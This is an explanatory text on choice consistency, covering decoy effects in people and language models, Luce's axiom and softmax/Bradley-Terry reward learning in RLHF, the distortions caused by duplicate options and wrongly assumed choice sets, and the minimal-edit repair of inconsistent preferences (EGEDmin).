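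The decoy may work partly by stretching the quality scale. With ratings from 50 to 70, the competitor's 20-point advantage covers the whole range, but once a beer rated 40 is on the list, it covers only two thirds. This doesn't seem to be the full explanation, because a decoy rated 30 should then work better than one rated 40, yet both raised the target's share by about 13 points. Another suggested explanation is that people save effort by making the easy comparison between target and decoy and skipping the harder one between target and competitor.

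For three decades marketing researchers treated the effect as robust. Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014), in *The Limits of Attraction*, then ran 38 studies and found it almost only where numbers described every attribute. In three of them, they kept the options the same and varied how they showed one attribute. Some people read a gamble's chance of winning as a percentage, while others saw it as the shaded part of a wheel. For televisions, they either read a rating of picture quality or looked at a sample picture. The target's share changed as follows when the researchers added a decoy:

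| Options | Participants | Numbers only | With a wheel or picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambles for about $200 to $500 | 507 | 14% → 28% | 24% → 26% |
| Gambles for about $12 to $33 | 791 | 21% → 37% | 34% → 35% |
| Television sets | 240 | 33% → 57% | 53% → 35% |

A larger repeat of the television study, with 4,033 people on the web, gave less clear results. In the numerical version, 16 per cent picked the decoy and the target's share fell from 29 to 28 per cent, so regularity held. The attraction effect appears only if we assume that everyone who picked the decoy was answering at random, and that random answers were split equally among the televisions. With those random answers removed, adding the decoy raises the target's share from 10 to 23 per cent in the numerical version but hardly changes it in the version with pictures.

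Across all the studies, significant attraction effects appeared in four of five tests that used only numbers, and in two of five that added pictures or words to a full set of numbers. None appeared in the 27 tests where people could taste, touch or see at least one attribute, or had only a verbal description of it. Some decoys seemed to put people off the target. When the researchers added a bottle labelled "Duck Fart Spring Water" to a choice between two bottled waters, the share of the similar Volvic Spring Water fell from 70 to 52 per cent.

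Frederick and colleagues conclude that the effect has little practical importance because shoppers rarely choose between rows of figures. That may be true of shoppers, but software assistants often do choose this way, for example when comparing restaurants by price, distance and average rating.

### Changed answers without a changed set

Before we attribute a changed answer to a third option, we need to know how often people change their answers when the options stay the same. In *Moral Change or Noise?* (AAAI 2026), Keswani, Cousins and colleagues asked people which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. They described each patient by eight features, such as years on the waiting list and number of dependent children. Each session had 60 comparisons, six of which appeared twice. The researchers shuffled the order of the features and swapped the patients between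 left and right so that participants would not simply recall their earlier answers.

The 404 people who completed three to five sessions departed from their usual answer to a repeated question between 6 and 20 per cent of the time, on average. Their answers were most consistent when seven of the eight features favoured the same patient, and less consistent when the features favoured different patients. This matters for decoy experiments, which use pairs where each option is better in some way.

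Two answers disagree more often than these figures suggest. Suppose someone departs from her usual answer with probability p, independently each time. Two of her answers differ if exactly one of them is unusual, which has probability 2p(1 − p). This is about 11 per cent for p = 0.06 and 32 per cent for p = 0.20. If a researcher asks her once with two options and once with three, she may well switch between the original two even if the third option has no effect on her. Switches are evidence of a menu effect only if there are more of them than would occur with an unchanged set, or if they lean in one direction.

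In the beer experiment, the reversals leaned towards choosing the target when the decoy was present. Huber and colleagues had 93 of their students choose again two weeks later, with the decoys removed. Excluding the few cases in which a student had picked the decoy, there were 541 pairs of choices to compare, and 109 (20 per cent) were reversals. In 69 of these, the student picked the target when the decoy was present and the competitor when it was absent, and in 40 the student did the opposite. If the decoy had made no difference, we would expect the two numbers to be about equal. The excess is 29, or about 5 per cent of the pairs, so most of the reversals look like ordinary instability. Comparing separate groups avoids part of this problem, because instability affects both groups, but instability can still make a real difference harder to detect.

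### Tests on language models

A language model assigns a score to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word, and converts the scores into probabilities. Suppose it has to answer with one of the labels A, B and C. If the scores for A and B are u(A) and u(B), then

P(A) / P(B) = exp((u(A) − u(B)) / τ),

where τ is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the output is. C does not appear in the formula, so with fixed scores the model would satisfy Luce's axiom exactly. But the model computes its scores from the whole prompt, including the list of options, and adding C to the list can change both.

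*Measuring the Machine* (2026) illustrates this with a survey question on how important family is in one's life. A model might give "very important" 84 per cent and "not very important" 7 per cent, a ratio of 12 to 1. If the survey drops the answer "not at all important", which the model had given hardly any weight, the figures might become 75 and 15 per cent, or 5 to 1.

Several studies report attraction effects in OpenAI's models. Valkanova and Yordanov (2024) had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 act as recruiters and added an inferior candidate to the shortlist. This made both models more likely to choose a similar but better candidate, even when the prompt warned them about decoys. Xie, Huang and Busemeyer (2025), in *A Study of Context Effect in Large Language Models*, found attraction and compromise effects in multiple GPT models, and also the opposite of attraction, in which the decoy makes the option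 it resembles less likely to be chosen. Goel (2026), in *A Study of Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models in Decision-Making Scenarios*, studied the decoy effect in gpt-4o-mini, a small model from 2024.

The order of the options can produce a false menu effect. In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025), models chose among three products in an online shop. Being listed first lowered a product's chance of being chosen by 37 percentage points with DeepSeek R1, 31 with GPT-5 and 16 with Claude Sonnet 4, although the last figure was not statistically significant. If a researcher adds a decoy at the top of the list, the product that was first moves down and may be chosen more often just because it moved. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025), which used LLaMA3 models to judge written answers, deals with this by comparing the sets {A, B, C} and {A, B, D}. Only the third answer changes,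 so A and B keep their places and the number of options stays the same.

A model's training data may also include descriptions of the famous decoy experiments. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) therefore used new products to test whether language models that imitate individual consumers could predict those consumers' choices.

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, asked twelve models, including proprietary ones, to choose among investments described by expected return and risk. They sometimes added a third, dominated investment, meaning one that was worse than another in both respects. They read the scores directly from models whose internal workings are open to inspection, which removes the randomness of sampling, and estimated the proprietary models' preferences from repeated answers. The models avoided dominated investments and ranked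 the others consistently, but adding a dominated investment could still change how strongly a model preferred one of the other two. Moving an option to another place in the list could also change how much a model valued it.

According to Buchanan and Foster, the order of a model's preferences is fairly stable but their strength is not, so the instability affects its choices only when two options are nearly equal. On this evidence, the models mostly satisfy the restriction condition, which concerns order, and fail Luce's axiom, which concerns strength. However, each model had to answer with a single token, and a model that reasons at length before choosing might behave differently.

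### Separating the shift from the noise

The most carefully controlled test, *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju, 2026), studied jev-1.13.0, a more specialised commercial model that receives a text and a list of labels and returns a probability for each label. The researchers fixed their hypotheses and analysis in advance and made 299,463 calls to the model. The model is meant to find the correct label, such as the topic of a news story or what a bank customer wants, so the probabilities are not preferences, but the design would work equally well for preferences.

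For each text, they took the correct label and the wrong label to which the model assigned the highest probability, then added a third label. They tried all six orders of the three labels. They measured how much adding the third label changed the logarithm of the ratio between the first two labels' probabilities, in nats. A change of 0.2 nats multiplies the ratio by about 1.2, and a change of 1 nat by about 2.7.

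The model sometimes gives different probabilities for identical calls, so part of any measured shift is noise. To remove it, the researchers ran every set of labels twice. Let d be the measured shift, n₂ the difference between two runs with two labels, and n₃ the difference between two runs with three. They calculated

d² − (n₂² + n₃²) / 2

and averaged it over many texts. Noise adds the same amount, on average, to d² as to the term they subtract, so what remains is the square of the real shift. If d is 0.30 and the repeated runs differ by 0.10 and 0.20, the result is 0.09 − 0.025 = 0.065, which corresponds to a real shift of about 0.25.

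Every added label shifted the ratio. A label from an unrelated subject received at most 0.1 per cent of the probability but still shifted the ratio by 0.20 to 0.23 nats on the two main collections of texts, compared with noise of 0.15 to 0.17. A paraphrase of the wrong label shifted it by 0.43 to 0.52. For bank queries, adding a label other than a paraphrase changed the model's top answer in 5 to 6 per cent of cases, though some of these changes may be noise.

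Adding a label similar to the wrong answer had the opposite of an attraction effect. It took probability from the wrong answer and so helped the correct one, by 0.10 nats when the label came last on the list and 0.18 when it came first. This doesn't contradict the experiments with recruiters and beer, because a decoy has to be inferior to its target, and a label can be similar to the wrong answer without being inferior to it.

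The paraphrase result is relevant to what should happen when an option splits or appears twice. When Rajput and colleagues added a paraphrase of the wrong label, the correct label's average probability fell only from 0.656 to 0.640. Luce's axiom predicts a fall to about 0.49, because it treats the paraphrase as an independent competitor as strong as the original wrong label. That seems wrong, since listing the same answer twice is no reason to believe it more. The result is a clear violation of Luce's axiom, but obeying the axiom would have been worse in this case.

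None of these studies covers the flagship models that the leading laboratories released in September 2026.

### When a model advises a person

A model's sensitivity to added options can also affect the people it advises. *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025), by the behavioural research company BIT, reports an experiment with 3,793 British and American adults. They could subscribe to a magazine online for $59, or in print and online for $125. Half of them also saw a decoy, the print edition alone for $125. In Dan Ariely's *Predictably Irrational*, a decoy of this kind raises the share of a class of business students choosing the combined subscription from 32 to 84 per cent, but Frederick and colleagues failed to reproduce that result. BIT also did not find this attraction effect among people who answered without help.

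The decoy did affect choices when participants had to consult Gemini 2.5 Flash first. When two subscriptions were on offer, the model could warn that the $125 price was an anchor meant to make $59 look cheap. When all three were on offer, it could correctly point out that the print edition was a decoy pushing people towards the combined subscription, and still recommend the combined subscription as the logical choice. The size of the effect on participants is less certain, because only 70 per cent of those who had to consult the model finished the survey, compared with 94 per cent of those without help.

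### Predicting choices from larger sets

*Utility Engineering*, a 2025 paper by Mantas Mazeika and colleagues, fits utilities to language models' answers to questions about pairs of outcomes. Even a good fit doesn't show that the same preferences hold in larger sets, where an added option might change how a model compares two others. Extending the result to larger sets requires an assumption such as Luce's axiom.

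Suppose a model picks A over B three times as often as the reverse, and B over C twice as often. Under Luce's axiom, the options have strengths of 6, 2 and 1, so when all three are available the model should pick A 67 per cent of the time, B 22 per cent and C 11 per cent. Now suppose that adding C lowers the log-odds of A over B by half a nat. The ratio falls from 3 to about 1.8, so the predicted percentages are wrong, but the model still picks A more often than B. If the ratio had started at 1.3, it would have fallen to about 0.8, and the fitted utilities would have ranked A above B even though the model picked B more often.

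None of the experiments above tested whether utilities fitted to a general-purpose model's pairwise answers predict its choices from larger sets. The results of Buchanan and Foster suggest that such utilities would usually predict the favourite when it is well ahead, but would be unreliable for close choices and for the percentage of the time each option is chosen. Predictions would probably be worse for long lists, since in the labelling model the shift between the two original labels grew from 0.26 nats with four labels on the list to between 0.80 and 1.02 with 255.

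A designer can keep added options from affecting a model's preferences among the existing ones by having the model judge each option separately, as many reward models do. When Rajput and colleagues asked a separate yes-or-no question about each label, adding labels changed the ratio between the "yes" probabilities by no more than 0.02 nats. But picking the label with the highest "yes" probability gave the right answer 8.7 percentage points less often than showing the model the whole list. One possible reason is that the labels help to explain each other. For example, "card problem" probably doesn't mean a lost card if "lost card" is also on the list. It may therefore be reasonable for a model's choice to depend on the other options.

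## Learning preferences from one option set and using them on another

Even a reward model that scores each response separately learns from choices that people made within particular option sets, usually pairs. It then has to score responses that nobody compared. Inferring scores from choices requires a choice rule, a formula that links how much a person values the options to how often she picks each one. The most common one follows from Luce's axiom.

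### The softmax rule

Luce's axiom requires the odds between two options to be the same in every set that contains both. Assume also that every option has some chance of being picked. Take one restaurant as a reference, and let v(x) be the odds of restaurant x against it. The odds of x against y are then v(x) to v(y), whether or not the reference is available. Since the probabilities in a set S must add up to 1,

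P(x) = v(x) / (sum of v(y) over every y in S).

If we define the reward r(x) as the natural logarithm of v(x), this becomes

P(x) = exp(r(x)) / (sum of exp(r(y)) over every y in S).

This is the softmax rule, under which an option's probability is proportional to the exponential of its reward. Dividing P(x) by P(y) cancels the sums and leaves exp(r(x) − r(y)), the same formula as for a language model's labels. Robotics researchers call the rule Boltzmann rationality and usually multiply the rewards by a parameter β, the inverse of the temperature.

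*RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) describes another way to derive the rule. Suppose each person's liking for an option is a base reward, the same for everyone, plus a random amount that reflects her own taste. The random amount is drawn independently for each option from a standard Gumbel distribution, which looks like a lopsided bell curve. If everyone picks the option she likes best, the share of people choosing each option follows the softmax rule exactly.

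With only two options, the rule becomes the Bradley-Terry model:

P(x over y) = exp(r(x)) / (exp(r(x)) + exp(r(y))).

Chatbot developers use this model in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Annotators see two responses to a prompt and pick one. The developers fit a reward model, a neural network that outputs one score per response, to make the annotators' choices as probable as possible under the formula. They then train the chatbot to produce responses with high scores.

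Luce's axiom constrains choices even when only two options are offered at a time. If every response has a single score, odds must multiply along a chain, so if x is preferred to y by 3 to 1 and y to z by 3 to 1, x must be preferred to z by 9 to 1. No scores can reproduce a cycle in which majorities prefer x to y, y to z and z to x.

### The duplicate problem

Suppose half of a town's commuters drive and half take the bus. The softmax rule gives car and bus equal rewards. If the bus company adds a second, identical bus, the rule predicts that a third of commuters will choose each option. That would require a third of the drivers to give up their cars because of a bus no better than the one they had already rejected. More plausibly, the drivers would keep driving and the bus passengers would split evenly between the two buses, giving shares of a half, a quarter and a quarter.

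The odds of choosing the car over the first bus then rise from 1:1 to 2:1, which violates Luce's axiom. The restriction condition still holds, because no commuter has changed her mind about whether driving is better than taking the bus. This isn't a decoy effect either, since the second bus is not inferior to the first. The Gumbel derivation goes wrong by giving the second bus its own independent draw, as if a commuter who dislikes the first bus might love an identical one.

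The economist Gerard Debreu pointed out the problem in 1960, and later researchers proposed rules that group similar options together. Under the attribute rule of Faruk Gul and colleagues, a person first picks an attribute, such as "bus", and then picks among the options that have it. The rule handles identical buses correctly, but someone has to list the attributes, and it treats each as a distinct category.

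Robots need something more gradual, because the paths they could take vary continuously. Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020) proposed a rule for this purpose in *LESS is More*. It divides each option's exponentiated reward by its total similarity to all the options, including itself. If we scale similarity so that identical options have a similarity of 1, and let s be the similarity between the two buses, the car has a weight of 1 and each bus a weight of 1/(1 + s). The car's share is therefore

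1 / (1 + 2/(1 + s)) = (1 + s) / (3 + s).

This is a half for identical buses, 44 per cent for buses with a similarity of 0.6, and a third for buses with nothing in common.

Bobu and colleagues tested LESS on people recruited online, who chose a path around an obstacle. When there was one good path on each side, 47.5 per cent chose the left. Another 37 people saw the same two paths plus two more on the right, and 41 per cent of them chose the left. This was significantly different from the 23 per cent that the softmax rule predicted, but not from the 47.5 per cent that LESS predicted. With so few people, the result is also compatible with many other rules that discount similar options.

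A robot that learns from demonstrations under the softmax rule learns too little from a path with many similar alternatives and too much from an unusual one. Bobu and colleagues had 12 people guide a robot arm carrying a coffee mug, with goals such as keeping the mug away from a laptop. A robot can't consider every path a person might have shown it, so it uses a random sample. In the laptop task, with samples of 100 paths or fewer, the conclusions from a single demonstration varied less from sample to sample under LESS than under the softmax rule. When the researchers pooled all 12 people's demonstrations, however, the softmax rule gave the more consistent conclusions. These results don't show which rule was more accurate, because nobody knew the participants' true rewards.

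### Choices from longer lists

In RLHF, duplicate responses cause the most obvious trouble when annotators choose from more than two. Xu and colleagues give an example in which 60 per cent of people prefer one kind of message, 40 per cent prefer another, and everyone is indifferent between messages of the kind they prefer. If a list contains two messages of the first kind and one of the second, people pick them 30, 30 and 40 per cent of the time. A reward model that assumes the softmax rule then scores the minority's message above the other two by ln(4/3), or about 0.29. With one message of each kind, the shares would be 60 and 40 per cent and the majority's message would score higher, so adding a duplicate reverses the learned order even though no one's preferences have changed.

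The same reversal appeared in a reward model built on a small version of PaLM 2, a Google language model. All the responses answered whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize. GPT-3.5 gave short answers and GPT-4 gave more informative ones. A simulated annotator, also GPT-4, preferred a concise answer 30 per cent of the time and an informative one 70 per cent of the time. After training on pairs, the reward model picked the preferred response in about 70 per cent of test cases. After training on lists with one GPT-3.5 answer and three GPT-4 answers, its accuracy fell below 50 per cent and it tended to score the GPT-3.5 answers higher. The annotator still chose a GPT-4 answer about 70 per cent of the time, but those choices were split among three answers, so each was chosen only about 23 per cent of the time, less often than the single GPT-3.5 answer at 30 per cent.

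Xu and colleagues suggest converting each choice from a list into several pairwise choices, though they warn that this may have other flaws. The most obvious conversion, recording the chosen response as a winner against each of the others, would not help here. The short answer is chosen in 30 per cent of lists and gets three wins each time, an average of 0.9 per list. An informative answer is chosen in the other 70 per cent and beats the short answer once each time, an average of 0.7 per list. This gives odds of 9 to 7 in favour of the short answer, the same odds that the reward model would learn from the lists. Asking annotators about each pair separately would avoid this, since the informative answer should win about 70 per cent of the time.

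Some training methods go wrong even with pairs of responses. Inclusive learning, for example, is meant to produce a chatbot whose responses reflect the range of people's preferences. It uses the probability that the chatbot gives a response as that response's value v in Luce's rule. Suppose 60 per cent of people prefer an idea that has 10 equivalent wordings, and 40 per cent prefer one that has n wordings. To match the annotators' choices, each wording of the first idea must be 1.5 times as probable as each wording of the second, so the chatbot expresses the first idea with probability 15/(15 + n). This is 60 per cent when n is 10, but only 13 per cent when n is 100. Longer answers usually have more equivalent wordings, so Xu and colleagues expect the method to favour them.

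### Near-copies in pairwise data

Xu and colleagues say that the flaw is not pronounced in the usual method, which trains a reward model on pairs. But Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) prove in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* that copies can distort that method too when annotators disagree. In their example, annotators rank three responses. Forty per cent rank them a, b, c; 30 per cent rank them c, a, b; and 30 per cent rank them b, c, a. When an annotator compares two responses that are next to each other in her ranking, she picks the higher one at odds of 10 to 1. The table shows how often each response wins, counting a comparison with itself as 50 per cent.

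| Response | Against a | Against b | Against c | Average | Average after copying c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 50% | 64% | 45% | 53% | 51% |
| b | 36% | 50% | 64% | 50% | 53% |
| c | 55% | 36% | 50% | 47% | 48% |

When the data cover every pair equally and training penalizes large scores, the fitted scores rank the responses by average win rate. Response a therefore ranks first at the start, but b ranks first once the data include a copy of c. No annotator has changed her ranking of a and b, so the learned ranking violates the restriction condition.

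The majorities in this example form a cycle, since a beats b, b beats c and c beats a. No set of scores can match all three results, so the fitted scores are a compromise, and copying c changes them by counting b's victory over c twice. If one set of scores could fit every pair, copying a response would make no difference apart from a small effect of the penalty. HodgeRank, which fits scores by least squares, is also sensitive to copies.

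Merging exact copies before training would solve the problem in this example, but not for two responses that differ by one synonym. Procaccia and colleagues instead weight the responses. They represent each response as a point in a space of possible responses and weight it by the share of the space that is closer to it than to any other response in the data. Each comparison then counts in proportion to the product of the two responses' weights. On a unit square, responses at three of the corners have weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a near-copy 0.1 away from the third response reduces the first two weights only to 0.34 and 0.24, and the third response and its copy have a combined weight of 0.42. In the voting example, if a, b and c start with a third each and c then shares its third with its copy, the weighted averages stay at 53, 50 and 47 per cent, and a remains first.

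Procaccia and colleagues prove that with these weights, the effect of a copy on the scores shrinks to zero as the copy approaches the original. The theorem assumes that similar responses have similar rewards for every annotator, and that the win rates in the data match those of the population. It does not cover adding a response unlike the others, which can still reverse the order of two existing ones.

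They also ran a small test in which gpt-4o-mini wrote descriptions of Paris that focused on food, art or romance, and also played the annotators, whose tastes followed the same 40–30–30 pattern. Under standard training, adding descriptions that focused on restaurants, which are close to those about food, changed the top-scoring topic from romance to art. With the weights, the three topics' scores barely moved. This shows that the problem can occur with text, but the researchers don't claim to know how common near-copies are in real training data. To represent the space of possible responses, they mainly used a cube, which they acknowledge may include many points that don't correspond to reasonable answers.

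Another approach is to abandon scores. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) reports a simulation in which RLHF almost always chose B when the options were R and B, but almost always chose R once a third option was added. A maximal lottery, which assigns probabilities so that no other option beats the mixture on average in majority votes, kept B's probability close to 100 per cent in both cases. In the example with the cycle, it would give a and c about 42 per cent each and b 15 per cent, and adding a copy of c would only split c's share. But if c were removed, a would get 100 per cent. This would change the odds between a and b, so maximal lotteries don't satisfy Luce's axiom in general.

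### When the learner assumes the wrong option set

So far the learner has known which options people were choosing from. Suppose instead that the Afghan restaurant is full one evening, so the diner goes to the Bangladeshi, and her booking assistant doesn't know why. The assistant considers two hypotheses equally likely. Either she picks the Afghan restaurant 80 per cent of the time when both have tables, or she picks it 20 per cent of the time. If it assumes that both had tables, the probability of the first hypothesis falls to

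(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.2.

If the Bangladeshi restaurant's reward is set at 0, the Afghan restaurant's reward is ln 4, or 1.39, under the first hypothesis and −1.39 under the second. Its expected reward therefore falls from 0 to −0.83. A second such dinner would reduce the probability of the first hypothesis to 6 per cent. If the assistant had known that only the Bangladeshi restaurant had a table, it would have learned nothing from either dinner, because she would go there under either hypothesis.

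People also sometimes fail to consider an option that is available to them. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive bag of peanuts in flashy packaging because she hasn't noticed the cheaper, larger bag beside it. A robot that assumes she compared the two will conclude that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

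The researchers tested such errors in simulations where a robot had to learn how a person felt about crossing lava and about taking longer to reach a goal. The person demonstrated the best path in her own set, but the robot assumed she had chosen from a different set. They measured regret, which is how much less reward the robot earned than a robot that knew her true set. Each row of the table covers 24 cases.

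| Robot's assumed set, compared with the person's | Best path in either set was available to the person | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller | Yes | 0.04 |
| Larger | Yes | −0.04 |
| Partly overlapping | Yes | −0.001 |
| Larger | No | 0.228 |
| Partly overlapping | No | 2.059 |

The errors in the first three rows did almost no harm on average. If the best path of all was available to the person, she would also have picked it from the robot's set, so the robot is right about what she would have done despite mistaking her options. Freedman and colleagues prove that expected regret is zero if she would pick the same path from both sets and if every pair of sets is as likely as the same pair swapped between the person and the robot. Individual cases could still go badly, with regret as high as about 1.17 in the third row.

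In the last row, the robot could learn the opposite of the truth. Suppose the person has only two terrible paths and picks the one with slightly less lava. If the robot's set includes her path but otherwise only shorter paths with less lava, hers is the worst in the set, so the robot concludes that she prefers more lava and longer paths. A few very bad cases, one with a regret of nearly 25, greatly raised the mean regret for this row. The median regret in every row was zero.

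Freedman and colleagues suggest that when in doubt, a designer should assume too large a set, because this makes the worst kind of error less likely. But the assistant that thought the Afghan restaurant had a table also assumed too large a set, and errors of that kind caused losses in the simulations. The assistant would do better to record which restaurants had tables when the diner chose, or to ask her when a choice looks strange. A choice from outside the assumed set is at least easy to detect, because the learner thought it impossible, so the simulations left out such cases.

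### Scoring responses unlike the training comparisons

A learner that knows the option sets and has a good choice rule can still score new options badly, because comparisons only provide information about how the compared options differ. Suppose a reward is a weighted sum of a response's features, one of the forms that Xu and colleagues mention, and the features are accuracy and length. If the two responses in every training pair were equally accurate, accuracy cancels out of every comparison, so the data can't determine its weight. A penalty on large weights would then set it to zero. The model may predict every choice in similar test data and still score a long false answer above a short true one.

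Comparing two options' scores can also be meaningless when no chain of comparisons connects the options. Suppose the diner prefers restaurant A to B in her own city and C to D in another city, both by 3 to 1. Adding any constant to the scores of both C and D fits her choices equally well. A small penalty on large scores would put A and C at about 0.55 and B and D at about −0.55, so A and C would appear equally good even though she has never compared restaurants across the two cities. The same problem arises with reward models, because annotators normally compare responses to the same prompt. A shared neural network may apply what it has learned from one prompt to another, but the comparisons alone don't justify treating equal scores on different prompts as equal quality.

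Selecting the response with the highest score makes scoring errors on unfamiliar responses matter more. If 100 unfamiliar responses are all worth 0, and their scores have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1, the highest score will be about 2.5 on average. It will usually beat the score of a familiar response that is worth 1 and scored correctly. Training a chatbot to maximise a reward model's scores searches much more thoroughly than picking the best of 100.

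For this reason, the standard method penalises the chatbot for moving too far from the model it started as. The penalty keeps its responses closer to those that annotators compared, but does not correct the reward model's scores for other responses. Developers can also collect new comparisons of the responses that the chatbot now produces. The experiment with questions about Oppenheimer did not test how well reward models handle unfamiliar responses, because its training and test responses came from the same two language models and answered the same question. If the features no longer make sense for the new responses, the problem becomes model splintering, which reweighting the old features will not solve.

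### Whether preferences are the right thing to learn

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues object to the aim of all these methods. They argue that people construct preferences from reasons and values, and that a score records the result without the reasons. A single score also implies that any two options are comparable, which would misrepresent Sartre's student. Because preferences change over time and with context, they think reward learning is suitable only for narrow tasks in which people are willing to trade their values off against each other. For other tasks, they argue, AI systems should follow standards appropriate to their social role, such as those for a good assistant, and the people affected should negotiate those standards.

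They also doubt that a better model of human error would be enough to recover preferences from choices. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed that even a bias towards simpler explanations doesn't rule out the hypothesis that a person systematically chooses what she likes least.

A defender of preference learning could reply that an assistant with a standard still has to decide which of two responses meets it better. If developers ask annotators to compare pairs of responses against the standard and fit a Bradley-Terry model to their answers, duplicates and unfamiliar responses will cause the same problems as before, because the method of learning from the answers is the same even though the question is different.

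This reply seems right about standards that a system learns only from comparisons, but it is weaker when people can state the standard and their reasons for it. An assistant that knows only a diner's past choices has to guess where a new Danish restaurant belongs in her ranking. If she has told it that an owner's payment is never a reason to recommend a restaurant, it can apply that rule to the Danish restaurant before she has compared it with any other.

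## Repairing a ranking by changing as few comparisons as possible

Whether a diner states her preferences or an assistant infers them from her bookings, they may contradict each other. Suppose she prefers the Afghan restaurant (A) to the Bangladeshi one (B), B to the Chinese restaurant (C), and C to A. She also prefers B to the Danish restaurant (D), and D to A, but she has never compared C with D. Her arrows are

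A → B, B → C, C → A, B → D, D → A.

Her comparisons contain two cycles, A → B → C → A and A → B → D → A. To produce a ranking, the assistant has to overrule at least one comparison, and a natural choice is to overrule as few as possible.

### Counting edits

In *Resolving von Neumann-Morgenstern Inconsistent Preferences*, niplav turns this idea into a method called EGEDmin. The name comes from "edge-graph-edit distance", the number of arrows one has to add or delete to turn one graph into another. EGEDmin compares the agent's arrows with every possible ranking without ties, and returns all the rankings that it can reach with the fewest edits. The cost of a ranking is a sum over pairs of options:

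- If there is one arrow between two options, the pair costs nothing when the ranking agrees with the arrow and two edits when it doesn't, one to delete the arrow and one to add its opposite.
- If there is no arrow, the pair costs one edit, whichever option the ranking puts higher.
- If there are arrows in both directions, the pair also costs one edit either way.

Pairs without a strict preference require the same amount of change for every ranking, so they don't affect which ranking requires the least. In effect, EGEDmin searches for the rankings that reverse the fewest strict preferences.

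For our diner, reversing A → B breaks both cycles, and adding an arrow between C and D completes the ranking. This takes three edits and gives either B, C, D, A or B, D, C, A. Every other ranking takes at least five edits.

Because EGEDmin never returns a tie, it sometimes changes preferences that need no repair. If the diner considers two restaurants equally good, EGEDmin deletes one of the two arrows between them and returns both orders. It also returns both orders if she finds the restaurants incomparable, so its answers don't show whether she considered them equal or incomparable.

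### Finding the cheapest repairs

A program could check every ranking, but there are n! of them for n options, which is over 3.6 million for ten. niplav gives another procedure and proves that it always finds the same rankings:

1. Find every smallest set of arrows whose deletion would leave no cycles. Graph theorists call this a minimum feedback arc set.
2. Delete one of these sets from the original arrows.
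3. List every ranking that agrees with the remaining arrows. To do this, put an option that no arrow points to at the top, remove it, and continue with the rest, trying every possible choice at each step.
4. Go back to the original arrows and do the same for each of the other sets.

In the example, the only smallest set contains just A → B. Once this arrow is removed, nothing points to B, so B comes first. C and D follow in either order, and A comes last.

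To see why the procedures agree, let e be the number of original arrows and m the number that point against a given ranking. The ranking has n(n − 1)/2 arrows and shares e − m of them with the original. We therefore have to delete m arrows and add n(n − 1)/2 − (e − m), which makes

n(n − 1)/2 − e + 2m

edits in total. In the example this is 6 − 5 + 2 = 3. Only m varies from one ranking to another, and deleting the m arrows that point against a ranking always removes every cycle. The cheapest rankings are therefore the ones for which these arrows form a smallest cycle-breaking set.

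Finding such a set can take a very long time. When the agent has a strict preference between every two options, finding a ranking that reverses the fewest of these preferences is Slater's problem, which is NP-hard. No algorithm can solve every case in time polynomial in the number of options unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. Since each reversal takes two edits, any program that carried out EGEDmin would also solve Slater's problem, so EGEDmin is NP-hard too. Finding just one of the rankings that need the fewest edits is no easier.

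A further difficulty is that one statement may produce many arrows. A diner who says that she prefers quiet restaurants to noisy ones has compared a lot of pairs at once. Rauer, Basu and colleagues (2026), in *Eliminating Inconsistencies among CP-Theory Qualitative Preferences*, study collections of such statements, made by several agents. If a program deletes single arrows, it may delete one that came from a statement and keep another that came from the same statement. The result may then not fit any selection of the original statements. Rauer and colleagues therefore discard whole statements. One of their examples, recast for restaurants, has five:

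- Quiet is better than noisy, however far away the restaurants are.
- Among nearby restaurants, quiet is better than noisy.
- Among noisy restaurants, nearby is better than distant.
- Distant is better than nearby, if the restaurants are equally noisy.
- Noisy is better than quiet, if the restaurants are equally far away.

The smallest change that removes every cycle is to discard the preference for noisy restaurants and one of the two statements about distance. The general preference for distant restaurants produces two arrows, while the preference for nearby restaurants among noisy ones produces only one, so discarding the second loses fewer arrows. Minimising lost statements can also conflict with minimising lost arrows, and both problems are NP-complete. In experiments with artificial preferences, Rauer and colleagues found that discarding the fewest statements struck a good balance between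 the two aims.

### When there are several answers

If the diner has no preferences among n options, every ranking requires the same number of changes, so EGEDmin returns all n! rankings. If the diner has only one preference among three options, it returns three rankings, as niplav shows in an earlier draft, because the remaining option can go anywhere. A cycle of three preferences also gives three rankings, one for each preference that could be reversed.

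niplav ran EGEDmin on every possible pattern of arrows for up to five options:

| Options | Possible rankings | Average number of answers | Patterns with a single answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 50% |
| 3 | 6 | 2.625 | 28% |
| 4 | 24 | 4.91 | 16% |
| 5 | 120 | 9.43 | 10% |

In random samples, the average rose to about 18 for patterns with six options and about 36 for patterns with seven. niplav conjectures that the average grows without limit but hasn't been able to prove this.

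These averages may be too high for an agent who has thought about her options. If we count every pattern once, on average half of all pairs have no strict preference, and swapping two such options when they are adjacent in a repaired ranking gives another equally good answer. For an agent with a strict preference between every two of three options, the average is 1.5 answers rather than 2.625.

Someone who has to act still needs to choose among the answers. niplav suggests treating them as ballots and applying a voting rule. For a cycle of three options, the answers are the rankings A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Two put A above B, two put B above C, and two put C above A, so majority voting restores the original cycle. A rule that awards points by rank gives a three-way tie.

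### When restaurants close

If C and D close before the assistant repairs the diner's preferences, the only arrow left is A → B, so A comes first. If the assistant repairs the preferences first, both answers put B above A, and B stays ahead after C and D close. EGEDmin therefore fails order independence. It also fails the restriction condition, because it ranks A above B when only those two are open and B above A when all four are.

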